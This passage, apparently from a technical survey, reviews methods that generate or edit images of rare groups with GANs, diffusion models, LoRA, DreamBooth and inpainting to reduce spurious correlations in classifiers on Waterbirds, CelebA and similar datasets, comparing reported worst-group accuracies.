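A single ordinary GAN can also produce pairs, without a translator. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) use one trained on CelebA with all its correlations left in. The GAN makes each face from a list of 512 random numbers, $z$, and the space of all such lists is its latent space. Moving $z$ in a suitable direction can add glasses to the face. But if people in the training photographs often wear hats and glasses together, the same move may also add a hat.

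To separate the two attributes, Ramaswamy and colleagues generate 10,000 faces and label them with classifiers trained on real photographs. They then fit two linear boundaries in the latent space, one for the target $t$ (the hat) and one for the spurious attribute $g$ (the glasses). A face's scores are $w_t^\top z+b_t$ and $w_g^\top z+b_g$, where $w_t$ and $w_g$ have length 1, and the sign of each score gives the predicted attribute. For each $z$ they look for a $z'$ with the same target score and the opposite score for $g$:

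$$w_t^\top z'+b_t=w_t^\top z+b_t,\qquad w_g^\top z'+b_g=-(w_g^\top z+b_g)$$

Many points satisfy both conditions, and the one closest to $z$ is

$$z'=z-2\left(\frac{w_g^\top z+b_g}{1-(w_g^\top w_t)^2}\right)\left(w_g-(w_g^\top w_t)\,w_t\right)$$

The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat component removed, so moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged. The fraction makes the step just long enough to reverse the glasses score. The more closely the two directions align, the longer the step must be. If $w_g^\top w_t=0.9$, the step is 2.3 times as long as for perpendicular directions. A long step may end in a region where the GAN makes poor images.

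Ramaswamy and colleagues give both faces the label that the classifier assigns to the first one, because the altered face more often belongs to a rare group, where the classifier is less reliable. They added 160,000 such pairs to the 162,770 real images and trained a classifier for each of 26 attributes, with gender as the spurious attribute. They report average precision, a measure of overall performance, and the difference between men's and women's false negative rates, but not worst-group accuracy.

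| Target attributes | Average precision, before → after | Gender gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 labeled alike for men and women | 83.9 → 83.0 | 16.7 → 13.9 |
| 6 labeled differently for men and women | 78.6 → 77.8 | 25.7 → 23.4 |
| 6 labeled inconsistently | 66.3 → 65.2 | 21.5 → 16.5 |

The gap shrank in every row, though by no more than about the margin of error of 3 to 5 points. The improvement depended on the altered faces. When the team added only unaltered faces from the biased GAN, the gap became larger than with real images alone.

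The method needs very few gender labels. In a test on four attributes, the gap was 11.1 with 10 labeled photographs and 9.6 with all 162,770, a difference within the margin of error.

It works less well when a group is very rare. For attributes where more than about 70% of the positive examples came from one gender, the gap was 23.9, compared with 14.9 for a method that learns a separate classifier for each gender and combines them. Blond hair, the usual CelebA benchmark, is one of these attributes, since 94% of the blond people are women. The boundary for blond hair had an average precision of 82.7 among women but only 19.8 among men, and the gender gap shrank by just 1 point. But the gap for earrings shrank by 8 points, even though 97% of the people wearing them are women.

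Reweighting the real images was again competitive. It reduced the gap across the 20 consistently labeled attributes to 5.7, compared with 16.7 for the GAN. But its average precision was about 2 points lower, and it overcorrected, biasing its predictions in the opposite direction.

### What diffusion models replaced

The GANs in these experiments learned each group's appearance from the biased dataset, sometimes from a few dozen photographs. Parmar, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of starting from a pretrained diffusion model in *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models*. Their CycleGAN-Turbo keeps the adversarial and cycle losses but replaces both generators with one pretrained diffusion model that generates an image in one step. A caption such as "driving in the night" sets the direction of translation, and training changes only a small set of added weights and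 one existing layer.

They compared the methods by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. For translating horses into zebras, CycleGAN scored 74.9 and the new model, CycleGAN-Turbo, scored 41.0. An early version of the new model scored 40.1 with pretrained weights and 128.6 with random ones, so the gain came from the pretraining. People preferred the new model's images to CycleGAN's in 63% of comparisons for turning night into day, but in only 54% for turning day into night.

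*CycleDiff* (2025) also uses a learned translator, which it trains jointly with a diffusion model. Other methods, including *DDB*, train no translator and instead edit part of a photograph with a text-to-image model. They do not need a large collection of images from the target group, but their results depend on what the pretrained model can generate. When Parmar and colleagues tested general-purpose editors on driving scenes, the images often looked unlike the photographs in the dataset. InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to written instructions, had an FID of 80.7 for turning day into night, while the original CycleGAN, trained on the driving photographs, had 36.3.

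## Generating whole images of rare groups from text-to-image models

A text-to-image model can also generate images of a rare group from text alone. These images often look unlike the dataset, as the driving scenes from general-purpose editors did. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new images, can reduce the difference. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, compare four options, from no fine-tuning to fine-tuning a separate model for each cluster of similar photographs. All four start from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the three that use fine-tuning need a group label for every training image.

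### Plain prompts

The simplest option is to prompt the model with the name of the group, as in "photo of a waterbird on land", which requires no training and no images from the dataset. To generate people without blond hair, Basu and colleagues use "blond hair" as a negative prompt. This replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so each generation step moves the image away from blond hair.

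Plain prompts often fail on Waterbirds. In a sample of images generated for "waterbird on land", more than half contained water, and adding "water" as a negative prompt did not reliably remove it. Such images are labeled as waterbirds on land during training but show waterbirds on water, which are already common in the dataset. An earlier method, FFR, used more specific prompts such as "photo of a flamingo on pavement", but this requires knowing which species and backgrounds the dataset contains. The generated images also don't match the dataset's style, because Waterbirds consists of pasted composites and Stable Diffusion makes polished photographs.

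Prompts that leave out the background may lower worst-group accuracy. Luo and colleagues doubled each training set by adding images generated from the prompt "a photo of" the class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5% on Waterbirds, barely changed on CelebA and rose by 1.4 points on MetaShift. Adding the same number of images from their fine-tuned generator, aimed at small clusters, raised worst-group accuracy by 4 to 6 points on all three datasets. The Waterbirds changes are weak evidence because results from ordinary training varied by about 4 points between runs. On CelebA they varied by only 0.3 points, so the 5-point gain there is more convincing.

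### LoRA and DreamBooth

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes each of the chosen weight matrices $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Basu and colleagues set $r=16$. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, that means training 40,960 numbers instead of 1.6 million. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the corrections are small enough to store one for each subject, which is useful when every group needs its own.

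Basu and colleagues train one LoRA model per group for 200 steps. They train each model on as many images as the smallest group has, which is 56 for Waterbirds and 1,387 for CelebA. For landbirds on land, they therefore use 56 of the 3,498 photographs. The prompts still name the bird and the background.

Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced DreamBooth for the narrower purpose of making new pictures of one particular subject, such as a pet dog, from three to five photographs. The method captions each photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token, a piece of text that means little to the model beforehand. Fine-tuning ties the token to this dog, while the word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about how dogs look and move.

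Fine-tuning on so few images has two side effects. The model gradually forgets what other dogs look like, and its new pictures tend to repeat the poses in the photographs. To counter both, Ruiz and colleagues first have the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of "a dog", and then train on those as well:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(x,\ \text{“a [V] dog”})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(x_{\text{pr}},\ \text{“a dog”})$$

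Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}$ is the usual denoising error, $x$ is a photograph of the dog, and $x_{\text{pr}}$ is a picture the model generated. Setting $\lambda=1$ worked well.

Basu and colleagues use the token for a whole group instead of a single subject. They report training each group's model on 100 images, although the Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. The prompt for Waterbirds is "photo of a [V] bird", so the token has to represent both the kind of bird and the background. For faces, they got more accurate images by also naming the class in the prompt. Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, but Basu and colleagues use LoRA, as in the previous option, so the token is the main difference between the two options.

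### One DreamBooth model per cluster

A single token may suit one dog better than a group like CelebA's blond men, who are many different people with the same hair color. Clustered DreamBooth therefore sorts each group's images into clusters by their CLIP features and trains a DreamBooth model on each cluster. The number of clusters per group depends on $M$, the size of the dataset's smallest group:

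$$k=\min\left(\frac{M}{20},\ 20\right)$$

For Waterbirds, 56/20 is 2.8, which rounds to 3, so each cluster of waterbirds on land has about 19 images on average. For CelebA, 1,387/20 is 69.4, so the cap of 20 applies and each cluster of blond men averages 69 images. Every group in a dataset gets the same number of clusters, so Waterbirds needs 12 models and CelebA needs 80. This also makes the clusters in large groups much coarser, averaging about 3,600 images for CelebA's non-blond women.

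Smaller clusters can make the generated images less varied. *ChimeraLoRA* (2026) describes how a LoRA model trained on one image reproduces its details but covers little of the class, while one trained on the whole class gives more variety but loses the details of individual images.

Luo and colleagues' SAGE fine-tunes one LoRA model for the whole dataset rather than training dozens of models. It learns a separate token for each cluster and uses prompts of the form "a photo of [class] [token]". This still took about 16 GPU-hours for Waterbirds and 128 for CelebA. Sampling the tokens of small clusters more often raised the estimated share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 21.6%, and that of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 12.5%.

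### How the four options compare

For each option, Basu and colleagues generated 5,000 images per group and kept the 3,750 that scored best on a CLIP filter. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on these images and then refitted its last layer on the real data.

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used UTKFace, a face dataset, with gender as the label and age as the spurious attribute. They selected the training images so that most females were adults and most males were children: 5,730 women, 636 girls, 934 boys and 103 men. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the original datasets. The generative results are averages of three runs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

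| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, real images only | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Plain prompt | 74.6% (2.90) | 76.4% (1.27) | 62.0% (3.89) |
| LoRA per group | 86.5% (3.81) | 82.3% (1.51) | 68.6% (3.91) |
| DreamBooth per group | 89.3% (0.75) | 82.1% (0.00) | 57.9% (3.91) |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% (0.92) | 84.1% (0.63) | 76.0% (1.22) |
| GroupDRO, real images only | 91.4% | 88.9% | 81.6% |

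All three kinds of fine-tuning clearly beat plain prompts, by 12 to 15 points on Waterbirds and 6 to 8 points on CelebA, but the differences among the three are too small to rank them. GroupDRO did better than all four methods on every dataset.

Fine-tuning also made the images more like the dataset. For blond men, the FID between generated and real images was 92.5 with plain prompts, 58.5 with DreamBooth and 46.9 with Clustered DreamBooth. The classifier trained on Clustered DreamBooth's Waterbirds images reached 87.4% accuracy on its worst group even before its last layer was refitted.

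The exception is UTKFace, where DreamBooth scored 57.9%, well below ordinary training. Basu and colleagues attribute this to low diversity. DreamBooth's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and demographics, while those from Clustered DreamBooth varied more in both and in their backgrounds. This fits DreamBooth's tendency to repeat its training images, but the evidence is only a visual comparison of samples. The standard deviations for LoRA and DreamBooth on UTKFace are identical, which may be a copying error.

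Before the classifier was refitted on real faces, plain prompts gave 68.0% accuracy on UTKFace, Clustered DreamBooth 66.9% and DreamBooth 56.2%. Clustering thus avoided most of DreamBooth's drop in accuracy relative to plain prompts, but it outperformed plain prompts only after refitting.

### Borrowing another group's generator

Fine-tuning a model on a group requires images of that group, so for a test in which 99.9% of the training images follow the spurious correlation, Basu and colleagues use a model fine-tuned on a larger group. To make waterbirds on land, they use the model trained on waterbirds on water and ask for land in the prompt, with water as the negative prompt. They make blond men with the model for blond women. The images get the look of the dataset from fine-tuning and the new background or gender from the model's earlier training.

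With DreamBooth, leaving [V] out of the prompt gave more accurate images, likely because the token had come to represent the original group, including the attribute that had to change.

In these examples the class stays the same and only the spurious attribute changes. On UTKFace, Basu and colleagues did the reverse, generating girls with the model for boys and men with the model for women. The prompt then has to change the class, and if the prompt fails, the image gets the wrong label. Some of the images Clustered DreamBooth generated as girls showed boys, and others were grayscale or looked unlike the dataset. All three fine-tuned options did worse than plain prompts here.

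### Newer generators

Newer models follow prompts more closely than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. They should be better at placing waterbirds on land, but their images are not necessarily better training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) used 13 generators to make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images. The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy on real photographs and on new images from the same generator.

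| Source of training images | Real photographs | Same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | n/a |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Newer models tended to make less varied images, often with the object centered against a plain or blurry background. A classifier can easily separate such images without learning what it needs to classify real ones. Prompts based on detailed captions of real photographs produced more varied images and improved accuracy, though fine textures remained poor. None of these generators was fine-tuned on the dataset, so the results are evidence against relying on short prompts but not against fine-tuning with LoRA or DreamBooth.

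In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) used DreamBooth-style LoRA to fine-tune a recent model, FLUX.2-dev, on about 50 images of a rare class. With four generated images for each real one, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.051 to 0.296 for cracks in magnetic tiles and from 0.193 to 0.686 for a rare finding in chest X-rays.

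The X-ray result is weaker than it looks. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks positive images above negative ones, fell from 0.846 to 0.677, so lowering the original classifier's decision threshold might have worked just as well. For tiles, the same measure rose from 0.141 to 0.313, so the images helped there. Both tasks involve a rare class rather than a rare group, and neither tests whether the classifier relies less on a spurious attribute.

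### New images or edited ones

Generating a whole image can give the classifier birds and poses that the dataset lacks, while editing the background adds no new birds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) takes the editing approach, using FLUX.1-Fill-dev to make four versions of each training image with different backgrounds. An editor that changes only the background preserves the bird's label and appearance, whereas a text-to-image model can produce a bird that doesn't match its label or looks wrong.

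Objects that interact with their surroundings are harder to edit. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skis, which rarely appear without a person. Removing the skier by inpainting leaves the skis floating in the air. A plain prompt for skis gives a plausible picture, but its viewpoint and background differ from those in the dataset.

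DecoupleGen fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2 on one training image at a time. For single-object images, it learns one token for the object and another for its context, then generates new images by combining the object's token with the name of a different context. It was tested on NICO, which has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, with 229,000 generated images added to balance the groups. DecoupleGen's images raised worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 49.2%, while images from plain prompts lowered it to 33.5%. The best method that didn't use generated images reached 43.3%.

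Feedback Guidance, an earlier method, also reached 49.2% without fine-tuning. It uses plain prompts but steers generation toward images that an ordinary classifier is uncertain about. Generating more useful images can therefore help as much as matching the dataset's style.

Editing has so far scored higher than whole-image generation on the standard benchmarks. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the editing method *DDB* reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 85.8% on CelebA, while Clustered DreamBooth reached 88.1% and 84.1%. The methods also select images and train the classifier differently, so editing may not account for the whole difference. Waterbirds also suits editing particularly well because its images are composites.

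## Editing real images with diffusion models

Two kinds of edit can turn an existing photograph into one of a waterbird on land. An attribute edit starts from a waterbird on water and replaces the water with land, changing the spurious attribute but keeping the label. An object edit starts from a landbird on land and replaces the bird with a waterbird. Because the label describes the bird, it has to change too.

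### Changing the attribute or the object

An attribute edit keeps a real bird and puts it in a generated landscape, while an object edit keeps a real landscape and puts a generated bird in it. Both produce a member of the same group. Both also usually need a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird, and an error in the mask affects the two edits differently.

| | Attribute edit | Object edit |
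|---|---|---|
| Starting image | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land |
| Label used in training | Waterbird, as before | Waterbird instead of landbird |
| The edit changes nothing | Correctly labeled waterbird on water | Landbird on land labeled "waterbird" |
| The mask misses part of the bird | The waterbird loses that part | Part of the landbird remains |
| The mask includes some background | Some water remains | The editor repaints some of the land |

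An attribute edit keeps the image's label, so an edit that changes nothing is nearly harmless and only adds another image of a common kind. The label becomes wrong only if the editor damages the bird. An object edit changes the label, so if the edit leaves the image unchanged, the result is a mislabeled image in the group that has only 56 real images.

It also matters whether the object or the attribute is easier to isolate. On CelebA, an object edit only has to recolor the hair, while an attribute edit has to change everything that makes a face look male or female without changing the hair.

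*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* argues for attribute edits over object edits, which keep the old background and any misleading cues it contains. But object edits work by keeping the background, because once the same forest appears behind both a landbird and a waterbird, it no longer indicates the label. Object edits can't show the classifier a setting that the dataset lacks, such as the shelves in MetaShift's test images. The paper's comparison with DDB doesn't establish which kind of edit works better, because the two methods also differ in their generators and training procedures. The paper also lists DDB at 88.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while the DDB paper reports 93.0%.

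### How DDB replaces a bird

DDB makes object edits. Suppose that one of the low-loss images it selects shows a warbler in a broadleaf forest, and that the warbler has to become a waterbird. *DDB* describes five steps:

1. **Learn a token for the new class.** Textual inversion freezes Stable Diffusion 2 and adjusts only the vector $C$ that represents a new token in the prompt "A photo of a [C] bird". It looks for the vector with which the frozen model best predicts the noise added to a few photographs of waterbirds:

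$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(C))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the compressed photograph at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise, and $\tau(C)$ is the encoded prompt. LoRA and DreamBooth, by contrast, change the model's weights.

2. **Mask the warbler.** LangSAM, a segmenter that takes instructions in words, receives the photograph and the word "bird". One of its two networks draws a box around whatever matches the word, and the other traces the object's outline. The result is a mask $M$ that equals 1 on the warbler and 0 elsewhere.

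3. **Add noise inside the mask only.** With $z_0$ as the compressed original,

$$z_t=(1-M)\odot z_0+M\odot\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\right)$$

   where $\odot$ multiplies position by position and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Outside the mask, $z_t$ equals $z_0$ at every noise level, so the trees stay in place. Inside it, noise gradually replaces the warbler.

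4. **Remove the noise** with the waterbird token in the prompt. The model fills the hole with a waterbird that fits the surrounding forest.

5. **Change the label** from "landbird" to "waterbird". A filter then discards edits that appear to have failed.

The same procedure with the landbird token turns waterbirds on water into landbirds on water. Masking, generating and scoring the images took about one hour for Waterbirds and five for CelebA on an A100 GPU, according to the supplement to *DDB*. SAGE, which fine-tunes its generator, needed far more GPU time.

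Because only the masked region can change, the new object has to fit inside the old one's outline, so a warbler can't be replaced with a heron without cutting off the heron's neck and legs. This limit helps on CelebA, where blond hair is often long or wavy and a classifier can use length and shape as well as gender to predict hair color. Recoloring a man's short dark hair blond keeps it short, which breaks both correlations.

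### What the learned token adds

Yazdan Parast and colleagues learn the waterbird token from waterbirds on land, even though waterbirds on water are much more common. This limits the errors caused by masks that are too large. If the mask includes some of the forest floor, the model repaints that too, and a token learned from waterbirds on water might fill it with water. They show this on CelebA, where some masks meant for the hair also covered the face. The token for non-blond hair came from photographs of women, so the model painted a non-blond woman. The image no longer showed the same person, but it still belonged to the intended group.

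They also varied the number of photographs used to learn the token on Waterbirds:

| Photographs used | Worst-group accuracy | Images the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learned token) | 88.9% | 1,018 |
| 10 | 90.5% | 818 |
| 20 | 89.9% | 804 |
| 30 | 93.0% | 737 |
| 40 | 90.3% | 782 |

Most of DDB's improvement doesn't depend on the learned token. Editing without one accounts for 14 of the 18 points gained over ordinary training, which reached 74.6% in the paper's comparison. The four settings with a token average 90.9%, 2 points more than editing without one. Some of that difference may come from having more training images, since the filter removed fewer of those edited with a token.

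The evidence that 30 is the best number of photographs is weak. Accuracy goes up and down as photographs are added, and 93.0% is the highest accuracy among four similar settings. Its reported standard deviation of 0.1 points covers repeated training of the classifier but not new tokens or new edited images, which could change accuracy much more.

### When the segmenter misses the object

LangSAM finds birds fairly reliably but has more trouble with hair and small animals. In MetaShift, some photographs labeled "dog" show a tiny dog, several other animals, or no dog. LangSAM then masks the wrong thing, and Stable Diffusion tries to paint a cat there. The filter removed 299 of the 400 cats made from dog photographs, compared with 134 of the 400 dogs made from cat photographs.

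On CelebA, many of the non-blond people are bald or wearing hats, so even a better segmenter would find little or no hair. The edits often came out corrupted, and the filter removed 7,439 of the 12,000 images meant to show blond people. It removed 869 of the 2,000 images edited in the other direction. These counts only roughly measure how often editing fails, since the filter can make mistakes.

Attribute edits have the same difficulty with small animals. *Breaking Spurious Correlations* makes four new backgrounds for each photograph and keeps an edited image only if a detector can still find the animal. On Waterbirds, the final counts are exactly five times the originals, so the detector rejected nothing. On MetaShift, 4,003 of a possible 5,615 images remained, including only 1,011 of a possible 1,835 images of dogs with bikes. If the detector can't find the animal in the original photograph,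 the method drops that photograph from training too. This removes real images in which the animal is hard to see, which may be the ones the classifier most needs to be trained on.

### Keeping the bird and replacing the background

An inpainting model can alter the object it is meant to preserve, even when the mask is good. *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (Rahat, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bird with a red ring around its neck. Generating the bird from text lost the ring, and editing the whole photograph turned the bird into something like a parrot. Inpainting did better, but it moved the ring in one image.

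AGA prevents the generator from altering the bird. It cuts the bird out, has Stable Diffusion XL generate a separate background from a prompt that doesn't mention birds, and pastes the bird on top after flipping, rotating or resizing it. *Breaking Spurious Correlations* inpaints the background around the bird, then pastes the original bird back using a slightly shrunken and blurred mask to hide the seam.

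Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested which mask errors do the most damage. Their method, AutoBackSwap, separates each training image into a bird and a background, fills the hole in the background with a GAN, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. A small network predicts the masks. It was trained on 287 images in which people had marked the squares of a coarse grid that contained the bird.

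Roder and Schweighofer then deliberately biased these labels. Counting a square as bird if it contained even one pixel of the bird made the masks too large, but worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. It fell sharply when the bird had to fill the whole square, which made the masks too small. Small masks cut off bills, legs and tails, which help to distinguish a gull from a songbird. These parts also stay in the background image, where they can appear next to a bird of the other class. For attribute edits, it is therefore safer to leave a rim of old background than to trim the bird. The experiment did not cover object edits, where too small a mask leaves parts of the old bird under a new label.

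The quality of the generator mattered much less. Filling the holes with each image's average color instead of the GAN's output lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. AutoBackSwap also worked without any minority images, reaching about 92%, compared with 33% for ordinary training. But the test images in Waterbirds are also composites, so pasted training images suit them better than they would suit natural photographs.

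### Editing the whole scene from captions

Other methods edit the entire image without a mask. An early example is ALIA, which Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*. A captioning model first describes every training image. GPT-4 then condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten settings that don't mention the class, such as "standing on a tree stump in the woods". A diffusion model edits the training images to match these settings, and a filter removes failed edits. Nobody has to write the prompts or identify the spurious attribute.

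Img2Img, one of the two editors Dunlap and colleagues tried, adds noise to the compressed photograph up to an intermediate level and then removes it while following the prompt. This amounts to DDB's noising equation with $M=1$ everywhere. A parameter called edit strength controls how much noise the editor adds. At low strength, most of the photograph survives and the edit may be invisible. At high strength, the animal's surroundings change, but the animal may change too, because the noise covers both. Dunlap and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, in which the result looks almost identical to the original, loses the features that identify the class, or bears little resemblance to the original.

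The paper reports that stronger edits worked better on a subset of iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras, as long as a filter removed the worst results. Accuracy was 67.5% without edited images, 76.1% with an edit strength of 0.3, and 84.9% with 0.6. The stronger edits also followed the text more closely, so the difference is not due to edit strength alone. The paper is also inconsistent about the settings, since its table lists a strength of 0.4 for iWildCam.

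The best editor depended on the dataset. On Waterbirds, Img2Img damaged or removed the birds, so Dunlap and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix instead. On iWildCam, InstructPix2Pix reached only 76.2% because it often gave the photographs an airbrushed look or erased most of their content. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's training data, which consisted largely of style changes to artistic images.

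ALIA reached a modest 71.4% on Waterbirds, about 7 points above the other augmentation methods. This figure is the average accuracy of the two classes, not worst-group accuracy. The training set was much smaller than usual, with 874 landbirds on land, 265 waterbirds on water and no minority images. Dunlap and colleagues say in their code repository that they reduced the dataset to exaggerate the benefit of adding real images.

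One weakness of ALIA is that it uses the same list of settings for both classes, so a waterbird may get a bamboo forest or just another lake. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that a future version could concentrate on underrepresented combinations. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) calls ALIA "open-loop" because it never revises its prompts in response to the generated images or the classifier's errors.

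### Instruction-based editors since 2025

*Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes two newer editors from the same family. FLUX-Fill, which *Breaking Spurious Correlations* uses for its backgrounds, takes a photograph, a mask and a description of what should fill the masked area. FLUX Kontext needs only a photograph and an instruction, from which it infers what to change. Its developers built it by further training a text-to-image model on both generating and editing images (*FLUX.1 Kontext*, 2025).

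An editor that needs no mask can change attributes that have no clear outline, such as gender. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) used Kontext to change the gender of CelebA faces while keeping the person's identity and hair color. Each original face was paired with its edited version, and both were supposed to receive the same prediction. With 1,208 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, below the 81.1% the paper lists for JTT. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points.

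Surner and colleagues also made pairs by swapping backgrounds in a version of Waterbirds without minority images, where 124 pairs were enough to reach 86.3% (standard deviation 1.9). They blame the weaker CelebA result on the edits. Gender and hairstyle are so closely linked that changing one realistically often means changing the other. The edited face also looks slightly different from a photograph, so the two images in a pair differ in more than gender. This explanation is plausible, because pasting a bird onto a new background leaves the bird almost untouched, though the two datasets differ in other ways too.

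Kontext also lacks a built-in setting for edit strength. *SAEdit* (2025) tried two substitutes, rewording the instruction to request anything from a light to an extreme edit and varying how closely the model follows the text. Neither produced gradual changes, and both distorted people's proportions, often enlarging their heads. This suggests that the trade-off between change and identity is harder to control with Kontext than with Img2Img, though the evidence consists of example images in a paper that proposes a competing method.

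The editor may also not follow an instruction to keep the hair color the same, whereas a mask limits where it can change the image. Without such a limit, an edit can add other attributes that often accompany the requested one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) gives an example from ACE, a method that edits an image to change a classifier's prediction. When ACE made young women look old, some acquired dark patches on their chins, because many of the older men in CelebA have beards.

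## Correlations the generator inherits, and generators built to separate attributes

The dark patches on those chins are a small example of a circular problem. Combinations missing from the classifier's dataset may also be rare in the generator's training images, so the generator may fail to produce the very images needed to train the classifier.

### Prompts for rare combinations

Basu and colleagues ran into this problem when they prompted for a waterbird on land and kept getting images with water. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) describes it as a general weakness of text-to-image models, which often fail when a prompt combines concepts in a way that conflicts with correlations in their training data.

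A generator can also introduce a correlation when the prompt doesn't specify a background. *Balancing Act* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion mostly put land behind "a photo of a crow" and water behind "a photo of a duck". These defaults match the correlation in Waterbirds, so images from such prompts would mainly enlarge the majority groups. This could be why adding images generated from "a photo of" each class did not help on Waterbirds in the SAGE experiments. *Balancing Act* trains a classifier to recognize land and water from the diffusion model's internal features, and uses it to steer generation toward an equal split of backgrounds. The evidence for birds consists of example images.

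Generating more images can help if a model rarely makes the requested combination, but not if it never does. If 40% of the images were correct, producing the 1,001 extra waterbirds on land needed to balance Waterbirds would take about 2,500 attempts and a reliable way to discard the failures. *RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for attributes that a model has learned but seldom shows, such as female doctors. It breaks the model's internal activations into separate features, then ranks each feature by how rarely it is active and how much its images differ from the average. Its definition excludes attributes that the model never produces, so the method cannot find combinations that are entirely absent.

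Fine-tuning can also teach a generator the correlation. In the test where 99.9% of training images follow it, Basu and colleagues used models fine-tuned on images of waterbirds on water to generate images of waterbirds on land. The table compares worst-group accuracy in that test and on the original datasets.

| Generator | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA, original | CelebA, 99.9% |
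|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 77.1% |
| LoRA per group | 86.5% | 61.5% | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| DreamBooth per group | 89.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% |

On Waterbirds, LoRA lost 25 points and ended up below plain prompts, probably because fine-tuning made it put water behind every waterbird. DreamBooth was trained on the same group but lost only 7 points, perhaps because the new prompts left out its [V] token. The paper tests neither explanation. All four options did far better than GroupDRO, which had almost no minority images left to upweight and fell from 91.4% to 23.5%.

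These generators could draw on what Stable Diffusion had learned from the web, whereas a generator trained only on the biased dataset has no other source of information.

### How missing combinations distort a diffusion model

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, studied diffusion models that learn from labeled attributes instead of captions. During training, they randomly blank out some of the labels, so that one model learns to generate blond people, women, and blond women. There are then two ways to request a blond woman. One is to supply both labels at once. The other is to combine two single-label requests:

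$$s(x\mid c_1,c_2)=s(x\mid c_1)+s(x\mid c_2)-s(x)$$

Here $s(x\mid c)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)$ is the score, the direction in which a small change to the image $x$ most increases its probability given the label $c$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is the score multiplied by a negative factor.

The formula is correct only if the attributes are conditionally independent given the image:

$$p(c_1,c_2\mid x)=p(c_1\mid x)\,p(c_2\mid x)$$

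In other words, once someone has seen the picture, they learn nothing more about the gender from the hair color. Applying Bayes' rule to each factor gives $p(x\mid c_1,c_2)\propto p(x\mid c_1)\,p(x\mid c_2)/p(x)$, and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the formula for the scores.

A model trained on biased data violates this condition because it learns the wrong meaning for single labels. What it learns for "blond" is an average over the genders $g$ that appear with blond hair in training:

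$$p_{\text{train}}(x\mid\text{blond})=\sum_{g}p(x\mid\text{blond},g)\;p_{\text{train}}(g\mid\text{blond})$$

If the training set has no blond women, the distribution of images conditioned on "blond" is the distribution of blond men. Combining "blond" with "woman" then requires an image to show a man and a woman at once.

The team tested this on handwritten digits in ten colors and counted how often separate classifiers recognized both the requested digit and the requested color in the generated image. The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model departs from the independence condition.

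| Combinations in training | Both labels at once | Two requests combined | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% | 0.16 |
| All, unequally common | 99.98% | 86.10% | 0.30 |
| Some missing | 33.14% | 7.40% | 2.75 |

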